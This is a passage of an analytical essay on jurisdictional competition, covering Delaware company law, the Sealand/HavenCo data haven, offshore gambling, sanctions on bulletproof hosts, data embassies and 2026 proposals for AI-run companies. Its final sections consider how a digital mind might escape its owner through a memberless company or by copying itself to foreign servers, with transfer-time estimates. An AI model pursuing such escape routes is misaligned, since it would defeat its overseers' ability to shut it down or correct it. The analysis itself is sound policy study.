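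By 1987, 35 states had reduced directors' liability in some way, and most eventually adopted Delaware's approach. Several recorded that their aim was to stop local companies from moving to Delaware. Indiana had gone further and abolished liability for negligence without requiring shareholders' approval. Romano thinks more states would have copied Indiana if they had been racing to the bottom. Three event studies found that Delaware's change had no significant effect on share prices.

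The episode shows that states respond to one another, but not that Delaware is in much danger. Romano argues that the mere possibility of a new competitor would keep Delaware attentive if other states could enter the market easily. Eldar and Magnolfi's results cast doubt on that condition. In their model, other states can't compete with Delaware by copying its statutes, because companies also value things that are hard to copy, which probably include its courts and the familiarity of its law. In 2013 Delaware still had 81 per cent of the companies that incorporated outside their home state.

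Mark Roe argues that Delaware's real competitor is the federal government. Congress can replace state company law at any time and has already replaced parts of it. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, for example, a 2002 law required managers to assess their companies' internal financial controls. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill that would have made large companies obtain a federal charter. On Roe's account, Delaware avoids rules that would provoke Congress, and its remaining rules are ones that Congress approves of or doesn't care about.

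If Roe is right, fear of Congress could explain why Delaware's law is good, so Winter's side can't credit competition between states. Good results in Delaware would then be a poor guide to the effects of competition between countries, because ship registers have no comparable legislature above them. Romano objects that Roe's theory can't be tested, since any Delaware law that survives can be said to have Congress's approval. One could test the narrower claim that Delaware tightens its rules when a federal bill gains support.

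### Shareholders and everyone else

These studies make it unlikely that Delaware law added as much as 5 per cent to the value of the average large company after the mid-1990s. A gain or loss of 1 or 2 per cent is still possible, and 1 per cent of a $100 billion company is $1 billion. The strongest evidence of harm concerns takeover laws outside Delaware, and even there the average loss was small. None of the data run past 2019, so they can't show how investors have fared under the laws that Delaware, Texas and Nevada passed in 2025.

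Nearly all of this work measures only shareholders' interests. Romano argues that company law governs relations between managers and shareholders, who gain or lose from it, so it should not significantly affect anyone else. If that were true, company law would differ from ship registration, where crews and coastal towns suffer much of the harm from an owner's choice.

A rise in share prices may not show that a state's company law has improved, because shareholders may have gained at lenders' expense. State law limits how much a company can pay out to its shareholders, and a company that has paid out too much may be unable to repay its debts. If a state loosened the limit, share prices might rise while the market value of the company's debt fell. Daines and Rhee would both have counted this as a gain in the company's value, because they took the value of its debt from its accounts and not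 from the market.

Workers may sometimes gain from laws that hurt shareholders. Romano reports that state legislators often passed takeover laws because they feared a successful bidder would close local plants or move the head office. The event studies estimated the shareholders' loss at 0.4 per cent but did not count any jobs the laws saved.

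## Can a server be put beyond the reach of the law?

A company can leave Delaware by filing papers, but a website operator who wants to escape a state's rules on what servers may hold has to put the data on a machine outside that state. A data haven is a place that operators choose because its laws, or lack of them, protect the data on their servers.

The term "data haven" began as a complaint. In the 1970s, several countries passed privacy laws for databases inside their borders, and some companies responded by moving their records abroad. A German association of detective agencies, for example, decided to move its database to Luxembourg. Government commissions worried that some countries would offer weaker rules on purpose. By the 1990s, programmers who distrusted governments had taken up the idea as a way to protect free speech, and in 2000 two of them opened a data haven in the North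 Sea. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, pieced together what happened from company documents, the founders' own talks and British government files.

### The platform called Sealand

During the Second World War, Britain built Roughs Tower, an anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off its east coast. The government abandoned the platform, a 120-by-50-foot deck on two concrete legs, in 1948. Roy Bates, a former army major, had run a pirate radio station on a similar platform closer to shore. A court fined him £100 because that platform was inside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three miles. Bates moved to Roughs Tower at the end of 1966, fought off a rival station's men with petrol bombs, and in September 1967 declared the platform the independent Principality of Sealand.

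British officials offered Bates £5,000 to leave Sealand, and he asked for £90,000. In 1968 his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a ship working on a nearby buoy, and prosecutors charged both men with firearms offences. The judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction, because Parliament had not extended the Firearms Act that far out to sea. Sealand's supporters treat the ruling as proof of independence, but the judge also said that Parliament could make such a law for British subjects anywhere. Officials then concluded that Bates was doing no actual harm and left him alone.

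Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles in 1987, which put Sealand's platform inside them. Britain has never accepted that Sealand is a state, and no other country officially recognises it.

### What HavenCo promised

HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met in 1998 on the Caribbean island of Anguilla. They decided against basing a data haven there because gambling and pornography were illegal and a court order could shut a company down. Sealand had no such laws, and the Bates family liked the idea. The business plan forecast that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year, and the founders hoped to take the company public at a valuation of $500 million.

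HavenCo would host gambling, adult pornography, anonymous payment systems and company records that the owners wanted to keep from the courts. It banned spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money. It promised encryption, network links to several countries, a backup satellite link, and four armed guards on duty at all times. Nitrogen would fill the machine rooms, so an intruder would need breathing equipment. If attackers got in, the staff would switch off or destroy the server and refund its owner anonymously. The founders told investors that in the worst case they would accept British law and run an ordinary British hosting business.

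### Few customers and an unpaid landlord

Much of this never existed. There was no nitrogen, and the leg that supposedly housed the servers was never full. The fibre-optic link to England arrived late, and its provider then went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage. The satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. When attackers flooded HavenCo with traffic, its customers' sites sometimes went down for days.

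HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month in 2001, and Lackey estimated that its prices were ten times those of comparable hosting on land. Few people needed what it sold. Professional criminals could rent servers from ordinary firms with stolen credit cards, and people who shared music illegally mostly did so openly from home. The Tibetan government in exile, a HavenCo client, later used a host in Arkansas, where American free-speech law gave it the protection it needed.

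The company covered its day-to-day costs but not its debts. It had agreed to pay the Bates family large sums, assuming that big profits would come within a few years. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed to stream films from Sealand, using legally bought DVDs and letting one customer at a time watch each film. The family refused because it feared the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand.

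That November, Sealand agreed to take over HavenCo, restructure its debts and issue the shares that investors had never received. Lackey handed over control of the servers. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his personal computers and never paid the $220,000 it owed him. Michael Bates, who by then ran Sealand, disputes this and says he also put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo for almost nothing. By 2007 the new management had banned copyright infringement and any pornography that was illegal in the EU. The website went offline in 2008.

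### Grimmelmann's argument about too little law

Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much. It tried to help customers avoid the laws of their own countries, but it needed international law to keep Britain off the platform and Sealand's own law to protect it from the Bates family. Sealand's constitution gave the prince the final say in making, enforcing and judging the law. The platform usually had no more than four residents, so there were no independent judges, newspapers or political parties to restrain him.

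Lackey could have sued in another country, but he saw that winning would disprove the independence from foreign courts that HavenCo was selling. A court that could order Sealand to return HavenCo's property could also order it to hand over a customer's data.

The argument explains why the founders could not recover the company, but not why it was doing so badly. With ten customers and such high prices, HavenCo would probably have failed even under the best courts. No government cut its cables or seized its servers, so we also can't tell from this case how well a successful data haven would resist a determined state. In a later summary, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, Grimmelmann limits his conclusion to HavenCo's model of using the smallest state possible. He adds that the founders saw Sealand as a temporary home until encryption made the location of data irrelevant.

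### Power, suppliers and network links

A server depends on power, network links, suppliers, payments, staff and users. A government that can't seize the machine, or doesn't want to, can act on any of these.

Bitcoin miners, who run large numbers of computers to earn cryptocurrency, depend on electricity that governments and grid operators can cut off. In June 2021 the Chinese province of Sichuan ordered power companies to stop supplying miners, who had gone there for cheap hydropower. Some miners took their machines to Kazakhstan, where the grid operator cut off their power in January 2022 during a shortage.

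Britain acted against pirate radio by targeting the stations' suppliers and advertisers. The stations broadcast from ships outside territorial waters and could be lucrative. By one estimate, Radio London sold more than £1 million of advertising in 1966. The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act of 1967 made it a crime for British citizens to take part in broadcasts from the high seas, and for anyone in Britain to assist the stations. It also banned advertising on them. The government did not have to board any ships, and most of the stations soon closed. But the Act did not cover foreigners who ran and supplied a station entirely from abroad, and Radio Caroline went on broadcasting from ships for another two decades.

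States can also block a server's traffic before it reaches users. Grimmelmann points out that Sealand would have been easy to block because it had only a few internet connections, and a country could have filtered out their addresses.

### Payments and online gambling

Antigua and Barbuda is a better test of offshore hosting than Sealand, because it is a recognised state with working courts. It began licensing online betting companies in the 1990s. Jay Cohen, an American, moved there from San Francisco to run one of them, and took bets from Americans by telephone and internet. When US prosecutors charged him in 1998, he went home to fight the case. His company's Antiguan licence was no defence, and he received a 21-month prison sentence, which a federal appeals court upheld in *United States v. Cohen* (2001).

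Other operators stayed abroad, and Congress targeted their payments. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 bars gambling businesses from accepting card payments, bank transfers or cheques for illegal online bets. Rules made under it require banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking such payments. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that earned most of its revenue from Americans, stopped taking their bets as soon as the law passed.

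PokerStars, on the Isle of Man, kept taking American players until April 2011, when US prosecutors charged its founder and seized its main web address. They could seize it because an American company runs the register of ".com" names. The prosecutors alleged that PokerStars and its rivals had disguised gambling payments as purchases of goods such as golf balls and jewellery. The payment law had immediately driven out a company listed on the stock exchange, but PokerStars, which allegedly hid its payments, stopped only after the criminal charges.

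Antigua also took the United States to the World Trade Organization for discriminating against its gambling companies, and won on appeal in April 2005. An arbitrator later allowed Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, far below the $3.4 billion it had asked for. The ruling did not reopen the American market. Antigua's courts could protect a betting company from the kind of takeover Lackey described, but the country could not make American banks send the company money.

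### Binance and the exchange without a headquarters

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, tried to avoid being based in any country. It started in China in 2017, soon left, and for years said it had no headquarters. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans from its main platform, but employees helped some of the biggest American traders hide their location.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking laws on money laundering, licensing and sanctions, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He still flew to Seattle, pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive and served a four-month sentence. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

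Binance was subject to American law because it had American users, so prosecutors did not need to find out where its servers or head office were. They did not have to capture Zhao either, because both he and the company settled, probably because an exchange that wants to deal with banks and large investors can hardly operate for long while evading American prosecution.

### Sanctions on hosting firms

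Some hosts sell criminals services that HavenCo refused to provide. The trade calls these hosts "bulletproof" because they ignore legal demands and complaints from victims, according to The Record. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* describes such hosting as a digital "safe haven" for cybercriminals. These firms can operate from ordinary countries and don't need a lawless platform. According to Daily Security Review's *EU Sanctions Stark Industries and Leadership for Supporting Russian Cyber Operations*, Stark Industries, which the EU sanctioned in 2025, was a British company that accepted cryptocurrency and rented out servers in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Turkey and the United States.

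Several of the most notorious firms are run from Russia, where Western police can't arrest the managers, so governments have turned to sanctions. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, which had hosted medical data stolen from millions of customers of the Australian insurer Medibank. Willkie (2025) reports that Australia had never before sanctioned anyone for providing the network infrastructure behind a cyberattack.

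The United States next sanctioned the Aeza Group of St Petersburg, on 1 July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the measures freeze any property Aeza has in the United States and generally forbid Americans, including suppliers and banks as well as customers, to deal with it. Foreign firms that help a sanctioned host may also face penalties. The Dallas Express reported that Aeza's leaders responded by rebranding and moving its infrastructure to a new British company, Hypercore. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as well in November 2025.

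The same round included another Russian host, Media Land, the man who allegedly collected its customers' payments, and the woman who handled its owner's finances. The EU followed in July 2026, when it and Britain adopted cyber sanctions at the same time for the first time, according to IELR's *EU Imposes Sanctions on Russia for Cyber-Attacks and Destabilizing Activities*. That month the United States also sanctioned First VPN Service, which had helped ransomware gangs hide their location. European police had already taken down its infrastructure in May, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

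Sanctions make it harder for these firms to buy equipment, lease network addresses and get paid, but Aeza's move to Hypercore shows that a host can change its name faster than governments can sanction the new one. The country where a host operates can do more if it wants to. Russian police had already arrested Aeza's chief executive and its general director because the firm hosted Blacksprut, a Russian market for illegal drugs. Russia evidently can tolerate a host that serves attacks on foreigners and still act against it when it causes trouble at home.

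### Why the server's location often doesn't settle the matter

HavenCo expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep records from the courts. An American judge could still order such a company to produce its emails, and punish it for refusing, because it would control them even though they were not on its premises. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), the operators of a fraudulent investment scheme had put money in an offshore trust, with a clause that removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to bring the money back. An American appeals court found that they still controlled the trust and upheld a ruling that they were in contempt of court.

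The same problem arises when someone else stores the data. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach data in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. It requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to comply with a valid order for data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

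The provider can ask a court to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance might break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Few countries have such an agreement. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's director of legal affairs whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent, and he said he could not.

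The CLOUD Act does not apply to a foreign host with no American ties, and it does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. A customer who alone holds the encryption key may therefore be better protected than one who merely picks a distant server.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers companies established in the EU wherever they process data. Like the EU's AI Act, it can also apply to companies based elsewhere. The GDPR covers them if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. EU law also restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. Concern about such transfers prompted the first warnings about data havens.

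Applying a law to a foreign company is easier than enforcing it. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for collecting pictures of people's faces without their consent. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and called the fine unenforceable. The authority said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

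When a French court ordered Yahoo to keep users in France away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, the company had French offices and sold advertising aimed at French users, so it had something to lose by ignoring the order. Grimmelmann points out that a company that wants to escape local law has to move itself offshore as well as its data, and most companies want to do business where their customers are.

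### Data embassies

States can also agree to place a server under foreign law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data centre in one country but under the legal jurisdiction of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of essential government records there, such as its population and land registers, so that the state can keep functioning after a cyberattack or an invasion. Under the treaty, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and they may not search or seize anything held there.

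Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg resembles, on paper, what HavenCo wanted from Sealand, but Luxembourg controls the territory and has consented. Luxembourg also has courts, and it has a reputation and good relations with its neighbours to protect. Estonia is storing its own records, not helping anyone evade a third country's law.

Some Gulf states want to offer similar terms more widely. A 2018 decree in Bahrain lets the law of a foreign customer's home country govern data the customer stores in Bahraini data centres. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), the law would create three types of data centre, including a "private hub" that only a foreign government could operate. Private companies could run the other two types, and foreign law would apply to the content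 stored there. Computer Weekly reported that some analysts also saw the plan as a way to obtain AI chips that American export rules then restricted.

The Saudi proposal is not yet known to have become law. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* expected the final text in early 2026, but Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reported that the draft was still under review that June. Even if it passes, it would do little for a business that wants to escape its own government, since that government's law could still apply to data held in Saudi Arabia. It would be more useful to a business that trusts its home law and wants cheap power or land abroad. That business would still depend on Saudi Arabia to keep its promise, and on Saudi electricity and cables.

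### Which offshore hosts have lasted

Most of the hosts that have lasted are in ordinary countries whose laws differ from their neighbours' on a few points. American servers carry hate speech that is illegal in much of Europe, and European servers carry gambling that is illegal in parts of the United States. These hosts have reliable power, cheap connections and courts that enforce contracts. Other governments may dislike some of what they carry but rarely think it worth a serious dispute with the host state.

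Gambling companies still operate from Gibraltar, Malta and the Isle of Man, but with less independence than before. Since 2014, for example, Britain has required a British licence from any online gambling company that serves customers in Britain, wherever its equipment is. An offshore base can still offer lower taxes and an experienced regulator, but a company must follow British rules to serve British customers legally.

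Estonia's data embassy has lasted because both governments want it. Criminal hosts can also survive for years if their home state leaves them alone, but they have to keep replacing companies and suppliers that other states shut down or sanction. Ordinary businesses could not easily work that way, because their customers and banks need to know whom they are dealing with.

Sealand has outlasted HavenCo by many years. Britain has had little reason to evict the Bates family, who have been careful not to provoke the government. Roy Bates told an interviewer in 2001 that Sealand would do nothing "anti-British", and that he had turned down many business offers because they seemed slightly improper.

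## Are states already competing to charter companies run by AI?

Governments have begun to advertise for companies run by AI, though they have few customers yet and most of the rules are still drafts. In such a company, a legal entity, an AI system makes the decisions in place of human managers. In mid-2026 Argentina's government asked its Congress to recognise companies that operate without staff, and a Delaware committee drafted a law for companies with an AI agent as manager. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by acting on its own, for example by placing orders or signing contracts. Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, already lets such agents register companies.

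### Bayern's company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already allowed something similar. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. A founder forms an LLC and writes into the agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then transfers the program and some money to the company and resigns as its only member. The company still legally exists, but nobody can overrule the program.

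The resignation is the doubtful step because, under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override, but other lawyers dispute this.

If he is right, the program could use the company to exercise the rights listed in LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), including the rights to own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. It could also set up companies for other programs. Bayern wrote in 2015 that legal personhood is "like fire: it can be granted by anyone who already has it".

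A legislature that dislikes this result can amend its statute, for instance by requiring every LLC to have a human member. LoPucki, also a law professor, argues that this requirement would achieve very little.

### Could one state ban them?

LoPucki expects companies with no human controller to do best in crime, because software has no body to arrest and no fear of prison. He gives four reasons why governments could not keep them out:

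- Software can lawfully control most types of legal entity in most countries.
- An entity can move to another state's law quickly and easily.
- Governments, especially in the United States, don't know who controls the entities they charter.
- States compete for charters, so entities would simply leave a state that regulated them.

Some common types of company must have a human director. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be human but has no such rule for LLCs. Britain requires at least one human director. A founder could get round these rules by appointing someone who signs whatever the program proposes, though victims and prosecutors would still have a person to pursue.

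LoPucki considers separately how easily algorithms, assets and legal entities can move. Someone can copy an algorithm to a foreign server if a machine there can run it. An entity can move by filing papers, and one with a single owner doesn't need the shareholder vote that Tesla had to win. Money can also leave quickly, but a warehouse or a vending machine stays where it is. The state where it is located can seize it wherever its owner is chartered, just as Egypt impounded the Ever Given despite its Panamanian flag.

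A ban would therefore work best against companies that own physical things or need local licences, and less well against a company that holds only cryptocurrency and sells services online. A state could also bar AI-run companies chartered elsewhere from doing business on its territory, because the internal affairs doctrine covers only a company's relations with its own shareholders and managers.

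When LoPucki complained about secrecy, most American states would charter a company without asking who owned it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from 2024 most small companies had to tell the US Treasury which people owned or controlled them. A company with no human controller would have had trouble meeting this requirement. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the federal government no longer collects this information about them. In Britain, by contrast, new company directors have had to prove their identity since November 2025.

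The claim about competition is the hardest to test. LoPucki thinks companies want no regulation, and that states competing for them will end up offering "no meaningful regulation at all". Delaware's concessions to controlling shareholders in 2025 fit this prediction. The large ship registers fit it less well, because they kept their standards high enough for their ships to use ports with strict rules. An AI-run company also depends on banks, suppliers and customers, so a ban in one state could make such companies less useful even if LoPucki is right that it can't abolish them. The proposals of 2026 give some idea of what states offer when they compete for AI-run companies.

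### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026, Argentine President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace a 1972 company law. The government wants to attract technology investment, and The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that officials present the reform together with a low corporate tax rate and a promise to leave AI itself unregulated. The bill creates two different forms of company, though the press has called the new entities "non-human corporations".

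The government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an "automated company" in Article 14 as a company of any ordinary type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its normal operation. It must include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and it can have an electronic address instead of an office. If its systems cause damage, it pays from its own assets.

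An automated company still needs owners. Article 1 requires one or more persons to contribute capital, and the company's founding document must identify them. But an owner can be another company, and one single-owner company can own another, so there may be several companies between an automated company and its nearest human owner. The draft forbids owners to hide behind front men. It also lets judges hold owners liable when someone uses a company to break the law or defeat other people's rights, although they must use this power sparingly.

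The bill's other new form is based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs partly on code stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger of the kind used for cryptocurrency payments. Members hold digital tokens as their shares. The bill requires more people for this form than for the other, despite the word "autonomous" in its name. Its administrators must be human, and it needs a human compliance officer wherever rules on money laundering apply. A promoter must also sign the founding document and has unlimited liability for obligations taken on while the company is being set up. That liability ends once the company is properly registered, so someone the company harmed a year later could not rely on it.

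Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) already have some choice of jurisdiction. *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (Pollio, 2026) reports that Wyoming passed a law to attract them in 2021 and that the Marshall Islands, which also has a large open ship register, recognised them in 2022. A lawyer told Pollio that Argentina's bill would be the first of its kind in the world.

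#### Who pays when the company can't

Another lawyer, Pablo Serdán, told Pollio that victims would bear any loss beyond an automated company's assets. If a company with $10,000 caused $1 million of damage, its victims would be $990,000 short. The same can happen with any limited company, including the one-ship companies common in shipping. In an ordinary company, however, victims can sometimes sue a director for personal misconduct, and prosecutors can bring charges against one. An automated company might have nobody to sue or charge.

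The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar objection, arguing that company law exists to prevent this kind of gap in liability. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built in Jayakarta's place. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

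Milei answered that a legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named entity to deal with. A registered company is indeed easier to sue than an anonymous program, but suing is of little use if the company has no money, and Article 14 requires neither insurance nor extra capital. Suleyman's objection is weaker against this bill, because it gives legal standing to the company and not to the software.

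#### The government's retreat

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, defended it in the Senate in June, saying there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The government gave way on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that someone would have to be responsible for each automated company (iProfesional, 2026, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*).

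Bullrich spoke of "physical, human" control, but she also said the managing body should include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be a company, so the requirement might not put a human in charge. The final wording was still open. A separate bill from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title. Under this bill, Argentina would also compete on speed by registering companies within 24 hours.

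The Senate did not plan to vote on the government's bill before the second week of September. On 27 September, the news agency EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still described it as a bill and cited experts who call the plan a leap into the void.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal is more cautious. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) but allow it only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its rules.

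An AI agent manages the AIC and conducts its business. The AIC must have exactly one member, which can be a person or a Delaware entity but not another AIC. If the agent stops managing the company, the member has to run it and appoint a new agent within 30 days. If the AIC loses its member, it dissolves, so Bayern's method would not work with an AIC. Applicants must also swear that they can shut the agent down.

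#### Capital and liability

The member would have to put in enough money for the business, including a minimum set by Delaware's Secretary of State. If the minimum were $100,000 and an AIC owed $400,000, the AIC would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or something close to cash. In return, the member would not be liable for what the agent did, unless the member used the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or let it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

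How much this protects victims depends largely on the minimum, which the draft leaves blank. Another clause requires the member to keep adding money as needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. A large court judgment would leave an AIC short of capital, so on a literal reading its creditors could make the member pay, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. The drafters probably don't intend this, since John Mark Zeberkiewicz, who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the reason to take part.

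Each AIC would also owe Delaware $1,000 a year in tax, and if the AIC became insolvent, that debt would take priority over all others.

#### Records and intent

The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The draft also presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intends any consequence a sensible person would foresee. These presumptions would let a court apply the many legal rules that depend on knowledge or intent, such as those on fraud, without deciding whether software can know or intend anything.

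#### Admission and time limits

A committee with ten voting members would decide who takes part. They would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, along with lawyers and AI specialists. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and applicants could not appeal to a court. An applicant could ask for an exemption from any Delaware rule, but the agency in charge of that rule could refuse, and criminal and consumer protection laws would apply in full.

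Before doing business with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose that it was part of a temporary test and explain how to complain. The draft defines the other party as an "entity", a term that excludes individuals, so on a literal reading an AIC could sell to businesses but not to consumers. An AIC could also harm people who had no dealings with it, and they would get no warning.

The sandbox would last 30 months and each test up to 24. The Act would expire 36 months after passage unless the legislature extended it. The legislature could also change or repeal the rules on AICs at any time, including for existing companies. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who worked on the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027.

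### Próspera's registry for agents

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, already accepts AI agents as users of its company registry. Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents* describes how an agent can form a company entirely through software, without a human filling in forms. The agent goes through the same checks as a human founder on identity, sanctions and who ultimately owns the company. Próspera promises to open more legal procedures to agents later. It does not explain who would pay if an agent's company caused harm, or whether a human must stand behind the company, although ownership checks are normally meant to identify one.

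The zone's legal position is uncertain. Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. Banks and courts elsewhere may hesitate to recognise a company registered there because Honduras disputes the registry's authority. HavenCo had a similar problem on Sealand, which no country officially recognised.

The table compares the options.

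| Form | Required human | Who pays for harm | Supervision | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina: automated company | At least one owner, which may be a company; the government has promised to add a responsible person | The company, from its own assets | No special regime in Article 14 | Bill before the Senate in September 2026 |
| Argentina: decentralised company | Human administrators and a promoter | The company; administrators for their own misconduct; the promoter until registration | Officials can demand information, but need a court order for protected code | Part of the same bill |
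| Delaware: AIC | One member, which may be a Delaware entity | The AIC; the member in cases such as fraud or too little capital | Committee admits applicants; officials can audit and suspend them | Draft; no debate before 2027 |
| Próspera: company formed by an agent | Not specified | Not specified | Checks on identity, sanctions and ownership | Open |

### The threat of moving offshore

John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the sponsors of Delaware's proposal, argue that the state must act or lose the business. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they warn that autonomous commerce "will migrate offshore", beyond the reach of any court, if the United States does not offer it a careful home. Both have a stake in the project. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State,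 and her office would collect the fees. She told a state commission in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

This kind of pressure usually comes from companies themselves. Meta, for example, was reportedly considering leaving Delaware before the state changed its law in 2025. Here, a state official is helping to make the threat on behalf of an industry that barely exists. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobby group had asked for the sandbox. But in April the billionaire Mark Cuban called for some state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and Delaware's governor replied "On it!"

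The warning also conflates two groups with different needs. A business that wants limited liability, a respected court and a bank account has little reason to turn to anonymous software on a foreign server, which can't provide them. Someone who wants to hide from the courts is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. Delaware's sandbox might therefore win customers from Texas or Argentina, but it would probably do little to reduce the hidden activity the sponsors describe.

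Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, has a better argument. He points out that AI agents are already making deals, and that it isn't clear who is accountable when those deals go wrong. Clearer rules could help even if nobody was about to leave. But they need not include a liability shield, because Delaware could make whoever deploys an agent liable for what it does.

So far these proposals don't look like LoPucki's race to no regulation. Delaware began with an admission committee and a time limit, and Argentina's government added a requirement for a responsible person after critics objected. Voters could blame either government for a disaster, and neither yet depends on income from AI-run companies. That could change if there were enough of these companies to pay for a noticeable share of a state's budget, as ordinary companies do in Delaware.

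Standards could also fall through mutual recognition. The Delaware draft lets the committee agree with foreign regulators that companies approved abroad can take part in Delaware's sandbox. If one of those regulators approved companies more freely, they might enter the sandbox without passing Delaware's own tests.

### Companies for owners, not for minds

All these forms serve the people or companies that own or use the AI. In Delaware's draft, the member receives the profits, can change the agent's training and can dissolve the AIC at any time. Argentina's bill also gives the profits to the company's members. Delaware's draft treats the agent as a "person" only in its role as manager, and defines an "individual" as a living human being. Próspera offers agents "legal personality, not personhood" and grants them no rights as persons.

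A digital mind that wanted to escape its owner would gain little from managing an AIC, because the owner could still switch it off. Bayern's company with no members comes closer to independence, since the program would control the company that owns it. But a human founder would still have to set up the company, transfer ownership of the program to it and choose to leave it.

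## Could digital minds move their computation to another country?

Even a program that controlled its own company would need a computer to run on, and almost every computer is on some state's territory. LoPucki's distinction between moving an algorithm and moving assets therefore matters a great deal for digital minds. Someone can send a mind's data abroad like any other large file, but the copy cannot run without chips and power, which are expensive and mostly in one country.

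### Copying a mind and running one

Nobody knows how much data a digital mind would need, so the numbers here are illustrative. If a mind took up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), a link carrying 10 gigabits a second would transfer it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. An emulation might be far larger, because it would have to record the structure of a brain. If it took up a petabyte, the same link would need a little over nine days.

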